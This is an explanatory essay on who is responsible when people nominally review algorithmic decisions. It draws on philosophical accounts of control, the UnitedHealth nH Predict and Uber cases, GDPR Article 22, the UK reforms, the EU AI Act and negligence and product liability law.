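The first step depends on what "answerable" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four kinds of responsibility. The supervisor is causally responsible for a wrongful refusal, because her click helped bring it about. She also has role responsibility, because checking decisions is her job. Neither makes her legally liable or morally responsible, and Porter and colleagues call it scapegoating to punish someone merely for holding a role.

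The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that some civil liability requires only a simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The first step is therefore more convincing for blame and punishment than for compensation, and for employees than for the companies that profit from the system.

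A person can also lose control through an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink before driving. The first step should therefore be to ask whether the reviewer could have prevented the error, either at the time or by acting differently beforehand.

The experiments on automation bias and time pressure support the second step, but a reviewer can have control over one kind of error and none over another. A benefits employee may be able to spot a mistyped date but have no way to know that the developers trained the model on outdated cases. Whether she is answerable depends on which error she missed.

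The third step is usually easy to establish, since organisations often say publicly that a person decides. But naming a reviewer doesn't settle who is liable, and others may remain liable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that a reviewer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk. The hospital triage experiment suggested that blame isn't a fixed amount, so naming a reviewer can add a person to blame without reducing the blame on anyone else. Liability transfers only if somebody else escapes it, for example because investigators look no further than the reviewer.

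### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that governments encourage this way of escaping responsibility. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by adding a person who approves everything. Green interprets the research as showing that people cannot reliably do what the other two kinds require.

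He thinks these policies do harm in two ways. They make officials and the public feel safe about adopting flawed algorithms, and they shift accountability from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the staff who operate it. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, it described the same algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a person reviews. An agency that describes its algorithm in both ways can take credit when it succeeds and blame the reviewer when it fails.

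Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. This is less of a contradiction than he suggests, since a score that made no difference to Loomis's sentence could still change someone else's. But his main complaint still holds, because the court worried about errors and bias in the scores and relied on judges to correct them without evidence that judges could.

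In a clear example of shifted blame, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

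The detective doesn't fit the second step of the argument well. If the match was plainly wrong, a careful person could have noticed, and Green accepts that the investigation should have been more thorough. The 96 per cent figure makes the arrest harder to excuse if the detective knew it, and makes his superiors more responsible if they never told him. He probably had some control, as did the people who bought and sold the system, but the police officers closest to the arrest were the ones disciplined.

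Green's evidence shows that officials cite human oversight when they defend controversial tools, but not that they would have given up those tools without that defense. His view of reviewers is also too pessimistic for some settings, such as the child-welfare office whose workers noticed many faulty scores. He recommends that an agency stop using an algorithm if it omits a relevant consideration and nobody can add it. That would rule out many useful tools, because no designer can anticipate every fact that might matter in a case.

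His main proposal doesn't depend on these claims. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, present evidence that the planned form of human review works, and win public approval. An agency whose reviewers catch errors could meet the second requirement by measuring how many they catch.

### nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth raises the same question about nurses, therapists and doctors. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded health plans for older people run by private insurers. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital, often in a nursing facility. An algorithm called nH Predict compares each patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in the facility.

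Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to deny coverage. The lawsuit followed an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint, citing STAT, alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, whether or not patients needed more care. The plaintiffs say they had to pay up to $70,000 to continue treatment.

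A target of staying within 1 per cent of the projected length of stay would leave staff almost no discretion if it applied to each patient. For a projected stay of 20 days, it would allow a difference of about five hours. If it applied to the average, a nurse with 100 such patients could add 20 days in total, enough to give four patients five more days each. To extend a fifth patient's stay, she would have to send someone else home earlier than projected.

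UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) uses statements by naviHealth's own staff to describe a two-stage process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. Only these doctors can deny coverage on medical grounds, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

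Even on this account, the algorithm can affect when a doctor considers ending a patient's coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay, though the company says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. A short projection could lead to an early review and referral. The doctor could still approve more days, if he has time to look at the case properly. If every coordinator referred one case a day, each doctor would have about half an hour per case in an eight-hour day. With five referrals each, he would have about six minutes. Both referral rates are invented, but they show that the number of doctors alone is a poor measure of how carefully they can review cases.

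In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the patients' lawsuit against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode it, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their insurance claims, and the judge will have to determine whether the company kept its word. That is narrower than the moral question, because a doctor could sign every denial, as promised, and still lack the time or freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

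The plaintiffs may soon receive some of the evidence on that point. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also hand over documents on whether the designers of nH Predict meant it to replace doctors' decisions. It does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data, so the case may reveal more about how staff used the projections than about how accurate they were.

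The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because naviHealth took over managing this care at the same time. A higher denial rate also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false and said that neither side had yet questioned witnesses about the facts under oath. It also asked to add a defence that people can't use such claims to challenge prices approved by a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed this on 1 September and told the parties to propose new dates for other deadlines (*Minute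 Entry*, 2026). Under the schedule the court set in May, the case was to be ready for trial around December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Three ways to judge who has control

Philosophers have tried to define control more precisely, and nH Predict is a useful case for comparing their definitions. Sterz and colleagues look at the reviewer. They say that her oversight is effective if she meets four conditions:

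- **Causal power:** she can change the system's output or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see what is going wrong and what would help.
- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to stay attentive.
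- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what the role is for, which here means reducing risk.

The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility. A reviewer whose oversight was ineffective can therefore be responsible for a bad decision if she had the power and knowledge to prevent it but did not want to.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the whole arrangement of people and machines is under meaningful human control, which the second triage experiment also varied. The first of their two conditions for such control is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They describe an image classifier that tracked the wrong thing. It seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it gave good answers on familiar pictures but would have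 called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped design or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both parts of the condition. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls the result a responsibility gap, in which no moral agent is responsible.

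Suppose a nurse works under the kind of target that STAT reported. An algorithm projects a 20-day stay for a woman with a broken hip. On day 19 the woman still can't climb the stairs to her flat. The nurse knows this and could approve another week, but she refers the case for possible denial because she wants to meet her target.

By Sterz and colleagues' standard, the nurse has causal power and epistemic access. She probably has self-control too, unless the threat to her job is too severe for her to realistically act against it. She is therefore morally responsible, but her oversight is ineffective because her intentions don't fit the role. The argument about liability without control doesn't apply to her, because she has control but the target gives her a reason not to use it.

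Meaningful human control gives a different kind of answer, which depends partly on whose reasons count. The arrangement satisfies the tracing condition if her managers understood what the target would do to patients. It responds very well to the managers' wish to save money, so it satisfies the tracking condition if that is the relevant reason, but not if the relevant reason is the patient's medical need. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which reasons count. They also say that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, so a system can meet their conditions and still be used to do wrong.

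The table shows how the answers change with the nurse's situation. It assumes that the managers' reasons are the relevant ones.

| The nurse's situation | Is she morally responsible? | Is her oversight effective? | Is there meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the patient's needs and wants to meet them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if managers want the same and understand the system |
| She knows the patient's needs but puts the target first | Yes | No | Yes, if managers understand the target's effects |
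| She has no access to the patient's records, and managers know it | No | No | Yes, through the managers |
| She has no access to the records, and managers assume she does | No | No | No, if nobody else understands the system's limits |

The last two rows show liability without control. In the third row, someone other than the nurse deserves the blame, and an investigator who looks no further than the nurse will miss them. In the fourth, the managers may deserve blame for not finding out what the nurse could see, just as the drunk driver deserves blame for drinking.

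Green would first ask whether the insurer should use the algorithm at all, and what evidence it has that nurses correct bad projections. His survey concerned government algorithms, but he thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. His test is useful before any patient has been harmed, but less so afterwards, when someone has to decide how much of the blame belongs to a particular nurse.

### Partial control

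One objection is that hardly any reviewer is powerless, and someone with a little control should carry a little responsibility. This is right, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how much. Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong recommendations in a year. A careless reviewer catches 50 of them. If she had been careful in the time her employer gave her, she would have caught 300, and with enough time as well she would have caught 800. The 950 errors she missed then divide as follows:

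| Missed errors | What it would have taken to catch them |
|---|---|
| 250 | More care in the time she had |
| 500 | More care and more time |
| 200 | Something no reviewer could do, such as fixing the system |

Her carelessness accounts for 250 of the 950 missed errors, or about 26 per cent. A careful colleague under the same time limit would still have missed 700 errors, and would not be to blame for them.

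The employer gave the careful colleague no more time than the careless reviewer, and she missed the same 500 errors. So the employer should still answer for those errors, even if the careless reviewer would have wasted extra time.

Usually nobody can tell which row a particular error belongs in. If a claimant loses his benefit because of one of the 950 errors, there is only about a one-in-four chance that a more careful reviewer would have saved it. The employer can fairly discipline the reviewer for careless work over the year, but it would be unfair to treat her as the cause of this claimant's loss, which would probably have happened anyway.

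### The duty to refuse

Professionals may also have a duty not to accept a role in which they can't do what they are supposed to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before he flies, he should check, or have someone else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a crash even if he could no longer prevent it when it happened.

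This objection is strong when a senior doctor agrees to sign denials in bulk. She can see before she starts that she won't have time to read them, she has the standing to complain, and she can probably find other work. If she signs anyway, her lack of control is partly her own doing.

But the pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and he can't repeat all of their work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that responsibility can trace back to those people instead, and that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check a system. Reviewers often depend on other people's work in the same way. A new reviewer can find out how many cases she will get each day, but she is unlikely to learn the system's error rate unless her employer measures it and tells her.

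The duty also covers less drastic steps than resigning. A reviewer can decline to sign a particular case, ask for the missing file, or put in writing that she has had no time to check. She gives up less by taking these steps than by resigning, so it is easier to blame her for not taking them.

### Liability as a reason to improve the tools

Another argument for holding reviewers liable is economic. If reviewers are penalised for errors, they will demand better tools, and employers will have to provide them. This works only if employers end up bearing the cost of the liability.

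A hypothetical insurer has 50 reviewers. A better screen layout would cost £100,000 a year and prevent 20 errors, each of which does £10,000 of harm. The layout is worth buying because it would prevent £200,000 of harm. If the insurer has to pay for the harm, it will save money by buying the layout. If the reviewers have to pay, each can expect to lose £4,000 a year. If they all insist on £4,000 more in pay, the errors again cost the insurer £200,000, so it buys the layout. But if they need the job too much to insist, or don't know about the risk, the insurer pays nothing for the errors and keeps the old layout.

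Liability can also make reviewers try harder, though effort doesn't help them catch errors they have no way to detect. Sterz and colleagues think people may be more attentive when they have to explain their decisions, but warn that a reviewer who must file a report for every override may avoid overrides she would find hard to justify.

### Someone to appeal to

People affected by a decision may want a named person who can listen and explain. A patient who calls an insurer is better off reaching a nurse who knows the case than a recorded message. Removing reviewers' names to protect them would make mistakes harder to challenge.

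The lawsuit against UnitedHealth gives this objection some support. The patients sued companies and named no individual nurse or doctor as a defendant. Their surviving contract claims rest on the company's promise to members that people would make the decisions. In this case, that promise seems to have left the company more exposed to liability, because patients could ask a court to enforce it.

Naming the person responsible for a decision is of limited use without reasons for the decision and the power to change it. According to UnitedHealth Group, patients receive a notice when their Medicare coverage in a nursing facility is ending, but they get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. The person who handles the appeal doesn't have to be the person blamed for a mistake in the original decision.

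### When the reviewer cannot refuse

These objections are much weaker when a reviewer can't quit or change how she works. Suppose a benefits employee has two children to support and can't get another job. Her manager assigns her 200 files a day and ignores her requests for more time.

The reviewer is still responsible for the errors she could have caught by taking more care in the time she has. She also shouldn't say she has read a file when she hasn't, unless refusing would cost her the job.

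Her duty to refuse the role is much weaker than the senior doctor's, but it doesn't disappear, because it also depends on how much harm the role does. Losing a salary might excuse someone for approving hurried benefit decisions, but hardly for approving air strikes on people she can't identify. Her earlier complaints count in her favour, and they make her manager more responsible, since he can no longer say he didn't know.

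The economic defence of holding the reviewer liable fails here because she can't demand higher pay or better tools. The same reasoning supports making her employer liable, since the employer can change how many files she reviews and how the screen is designed. An employer that has to pay for errors has a reason to find out how many she makes when reviewing 200 files a day.

The agency can still print the reviewer's name on a letter so that claimants know whom to call, as long as the agency itself accepts liability for the errors she had no time to find.

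## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

An agency that gives a reviewer 200 files a day might not pay for the errors she misses unless the law requires it. Europe's best-known rule on automated decisions applies only when no person takes a real part in them, so organisations have a reason to add a person.

### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side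 and contest the result. Other articles require it to explain the logic involved. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that Article 22 remains in force in the EU.

These duties apply only to "solely" automated decisions. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that this qualification has long been a concern.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 loan applications a year. Checking each refusal for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours, while clicking "confirm" after five seconds would take about 139 hours. If a click were enough to make the decision human, the lender could avoid Article 22 with less than four weeks of one employee's time.

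Guidelines from European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Courts then had to decide what that meant for companies in practice.

### Uber's fraud reviewers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

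The court found that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means, although the review looked serious on paper. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A lower court had accepted the reviews as human involvement.

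The remaining driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account. The court thought this made actual human intervention plausible enough.

An interview is reasonable evidence of human involvement, but it does not prove that the interviewer could have changed the outcome. An employee might also correct a false accusation by checking trip records, without speaking to the driver. The drivers won because of what Uber failed to show, so a company that relies on its reviewers needs evidence of what they examined and how it affected their decisions.

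Uber was slow to comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling against the company that October, with a penalty of €584,000.

A much larger penalty followed in 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the violations but is appealing, so the fine is not yet final.

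Other algorithmic decisions about drivers are harder for a person to review. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. Nobody could review each of those decisions while a passenger waits. If the claim succeeds, Uber could not realistically comply by adding a reviewer and would need one of Article 22's exceptions or a different system.

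The EU has also passed the Platform Work Directive, which limits automated deactivation of workers' accounts. Member states were still writing it into national law in August 2026, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

### When the score is the decision

The Amsterdam court examined what Uber's employees had done. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gives banks and other companies scores that predict whether people will repay.

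A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that argument. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The referring German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low, so the score had a determining role and itself counted as a decision.

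If the CJEU had treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court wanted to close this gap, and warned that a narrow reading of Article 22 would let companies circumvent it by splitting the process between them. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

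The court did not say what percentage of the time a bank must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. "Almost all cases" was a finding about German lending.

A test based on how often people follow the system can also bring a company under Article 22 when its reviewers are careful. The best possible reviewer of a very accurate system might override it only once in 1,000 cases. If a bank's loan officers read every file and still agreed with nearly every low score, the score would probably count as the decision under SCHUFA. That would help an applicant who wants to know why her score was low.

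The Amsterdam test has the opposite weakness. It depends on whether a person had real influence over the decision, and most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues had plenty of influence but made worse decisions than the algorithm. Article 22 protects people from decisions made without human involvement, but a reviewer who makes those decisions worse can still satisfy it.

### Losing the right to an explanation

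Meaningful human review can also remove the affected person's right to information about the algorithm's logic. The Amsterdam court held that this GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. It therefore rejected the request from the driver whom Uber had interviewed, but granted those of the other three. Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold everything from them.

Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person makes the final call. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated. His argument is persuasive when a busy employee reviews a loan application. The employee may have relied on a score without telling the applicant, so she needs to know about it at least as much as an applicant whom software rejected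 outright.

### Britain's version

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles were not yet in force in late January 2026, but Eduverse has since listed them as current law.

British law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a nominal reviewer should not be enough to avoid the rules on such decisions. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

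The rules are looser than the EU's. Organisations can generally make solely automated decisions if they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A restriction close to the old one remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Because full automation is now lawful in more cases, organisations have less reason to pretend that a person decided, but they still have some because a decision with meaningful human involvement doesn't trigger these safeguards.

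The safeguards for automated decisions may not cover the tenant who asked DWP for a £400 advance. If an employee examined all the available information before she refused him, her involvement was probably meaningful, and the safeguards would then not require DWP to tell him that a model had picked out his request.

Ministers can also define by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, subject to Parliament's approval. They could use this power to require that reviewers have the case file and enough time, or to accept a quick confirmation as meaningful.

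### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this problem because its duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A system used in a high-risk area, such as hiring or credit scoring, remains high-risk even when an employee confirms its output.

Article 14 concerns design. The provider has to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

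- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

With some exceptions, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before the deployer acts on it. This should help against one person's lapse, but less against a resemblance that would fool both.

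Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues' 2026 guidance for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*). They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If they break these duties, they face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

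The provider and the hospital depend on each other. A hospital has failed to give its doctors authority if it forbids them to use the override button the provider built, and even well-trained doctors can't make up for a provider's failure if the system hides its warnings.

The Act also reduces the gap in the right to an explanation. As Dennstädt and colleagues describe it, deployers must explain to affected people, on request, what part a high-risk system played in a decision. The person does not have to show that the system decided alone. The European Commission's original proposal included no right to an explanation, as Metikoš complained in 2023.

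These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how organisations use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until those dates, a deployer that gives its reviewers no training does not break Article 26, though it may break other laws. Some organisations may need the extra time. In a survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

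### What the Act leaves open

Neither article sets a number of cases per hour, a minimum catch rate or a way to measure whether oversight is effective. Suppose an agency gives a benefits employee a week of training, formal authority to override the AI and 200 files a day. The agency and its regulator could reasonably disagree about whether "necessary support" includes time to review the files, and so about whether she has it.

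The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. A provider could meet it with an on-screen warning, and wrong suggestions misled even the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

McClune (2026) complains in the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody specifies how to comply or who the reviewer should be. Some of this vagueness is defensible. A radiologist and a recruiter need different skills and different amounts of time, so a single review time would not suit both. But the Act could have required each deployer to set its own review time and show evidence for it, which is close to what Green proposed for government algorithms.

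McClune also argues that the Act requires someone who can override the AI, while "the systems penalize exactly that person". Article 26 only partly solves this problem. If an employer punished a nurse every time she departed from an algorithm's projection, she would have little real authority, so the employer would arguably be in breach of the article. But she would need a regulator to accept that argument, probably after she had already lost her job.

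### The operator who had one second

A regulator's fine does not compensate the person a decision harmed. To get compensation, that person may have to sue for negligence and show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm.

Suppose a warehouse employee watches a robot and can press a stop button. An alarm sounds one second before the robot hits a colleague, but even an alert, well-trained person needs two and a half seconds to react. Her failure to stop the robot was not negligent, because more care in that second would have changed nothing. If the alarm had sounded ten seconds earlier and she had been asleep, her failure probably would have been negligent.

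The employer is in a different position, because it had months to prepare. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses such cases with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an earlier alarm would cost £8,000 a year and remove a 5 per cent yearly chance of an injury worth £400,000. The expected harm is £20,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the alarm, so the employer was negligent not to install it. If the manufacturer could have built in the same alarm for £500, that would be a reason to hold it liable, because it could have prevented the accident most cheaply.

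Htin applies the formula to a doctor who has to verify an AI that finds tumours from patterns no human can see. The burden of checking approaches infinity, so Htin concludes that the doctor is not negligent for failing to check. This is right if she has only the image, but if she also has the patient's history or can order another test, she can take a precaution with a much smaller burden.

An operator who should win under the formula could still lose in court. Htin warns that courts may conclude someone was careless just because an accident happened, especially when nobody can reconstruct why the AI failed. Avery's mock jurors also blamed people who could hardly have coped.

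To reduce that risk, Htin wants courts to demand more of the organisations that develop and deploy AI. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned a person to oversee the system without designing the work around human limits, including training for what to do when the system fails. Developers would have to show that a person can oversee their product. If the AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

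Most of this is a proposal rather than current law, although Htin notes that Texas already protects developers who comply with such standards. The value of that protection depends on the standard, because a developer could document every step of its risk management and still sell a system that reviewers have no practical way to check.

### Silva Urdaneta's four conditions

The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta starts from the gap between signing a decision and controlling it. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), she proposes four conditions for effective human control:

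- **Access to relevant information.** A supervisor who cannot open the case files lacks it.
- **Functional understanding.** The reviewer needs to know what the system does and where it tends to fail, though presumably not how its code works.
- **A real possibility of contradiction.** A reviewer may lack this if disagreeing with the system would cost her job.
- **Effective power to intervene.** The warehouse employee with one second to react has a button but not this power.

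Silva Urdaneta does not give these examples herself. Her conditions overlap with those of Sterz and colleagues, but she also asks whether the reviewer actually used their control, because she wants to determine who is liable for a particular harm. A doctor who meets all four conditions but signs without reading is at fault.

A person at fault is liable only if the claimant shows that the fault caused the harm. If a reviewer never opened a file, but nothing in it would have revealed the error, her carelessness did not cause the harm.

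Often nobody knows whether a reviewer's carelessness caused a particular loss. In the previous section's example, a careless reviewer missed 950 errors, and she would have caught 250 of them if she had taken more care in the time she had. A claimant who lost €10,000 through one of the 950 can show only a 26 per cent chance that her carelessness cost him the money. If the law requires him to show that it more likely than not did, he gets nothing from her. Silva Urdaneta points to the doctrine of loss of chance, under which people are compensated for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. On these figures, he might receive €2,600.

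The claimant has a stronger case if he can also rely on the employer's failure to give the reviewer enough time. Together, the two failures account for 750 of the 950 errors, or 79 per cent, so he could pass the ordinary test. Whether he can combine them depends on the country. Silva Urdaneta compares Spain and France and concludes that their rules on evidence and employers' liability may lead to materially different results.

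She also rejects the idea that liability moves automatically to the deployer or provider when a reviewer lacks control. A court has to determine who controlled the relevant conditions. Perhaps neither the hospital nor its doctor was negligent if the provider hid a known fault from the hospital, while the provider may not have been negligent if the hospital ignored its instructions.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. On her reading, though, breaching them is not enough to make an organisation liable. A deployer that never trained its reviewer has breached Article 26, but it owes the claimant nothing if training would not have helped the reviewer notice the error.

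### When the software itself is defective

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. A patient who sues the maker of diagnostic software would not have to prove that a programmer or a doctor was careless, but he would normally have to show that the software was defective and that the defect injured him. That is difficult when even the developer cannot explain an output.

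The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to show that an AI system harmed them. According to Htin, if the system's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to explain how it caused the harm, the court presumes that it did. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as its logs. The rule gives developers a reason to keep good records and to build systems whose failures they can explain.

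The directive is less useful when an organisation deploys working software badly. If a benefits model performs as its maker promised, but the agency gives each reviewer two minutes per file, the product may not be defective. Htin treats negligence law as the essential fallback in such cases.

### Who pays if the signature was empty

A supervisor who approves 500 decisions with one click has signed off on decisions they did not control. The table shows who would be held responsible for a wrong decision under each set of rules, if the rules cover it.

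| Rules | Who answers | What her signature changes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides, or the supplier of a score that settles the result | Nothing, if the court finds her review symbolic |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | The organisation that decides | Nothing, unless her involvement was meaningful |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider or the deployer, depending on who broke its duty | Nothing |
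| Negligence | Anyone whose lack of care caused the harm | It may make her a defendant, though she can argue that no care would have helped |
| Product liability | The maker of the defective software | Little, because nobody has to prove fault |

The first three sets of rules penalise organisations, which can change how review works. Negligence law can do the same, but only if the claimant and the court look beyond the person who signed. Criminal law is the least certain to reach the organisation, since prosecutors charged the safety driver in Tempe but found no basis for charging Uber.

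A reviewer who wants to show that she had no control needs evidence of, for example, what appeared on her screen, how long she had for each case and whether the software accepted her corrections. Silva Urdaneta calls this traceability and treats it as separate from control, because even a perfect log doesn't give a reviewer the power to stop anything. But the employer usually holds the log, and if it didn't keep one, the reviewer's name may be the clearest evidence in the case.

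## How can an organisation test and improve its human review?

An employer that logs what its reviewers see and do can also use the log to find out whether their review works. It first needs a standard for "works", and Schlicker and colleagues suggest two. One is that people and the system together do better than the system alone. The other is that together they do no worse than people working without the system. People working with the failing heart-sound AI met the first standard but not the second. An employer should use the first standard if it could automate the decision, and the second if it could stop using the system.

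### What to record

A complete record of a case contains the reviewer's first judgement, the system's output, the final decision and, once somebody knows it, the right answer. For yes-or-no decisions, the cases where reviewer and system disagree at first are the most informative:

| Reviewer's first judgement | System's output | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | She caught an error |
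| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She gave up a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The system corrected her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She rejected good advice |

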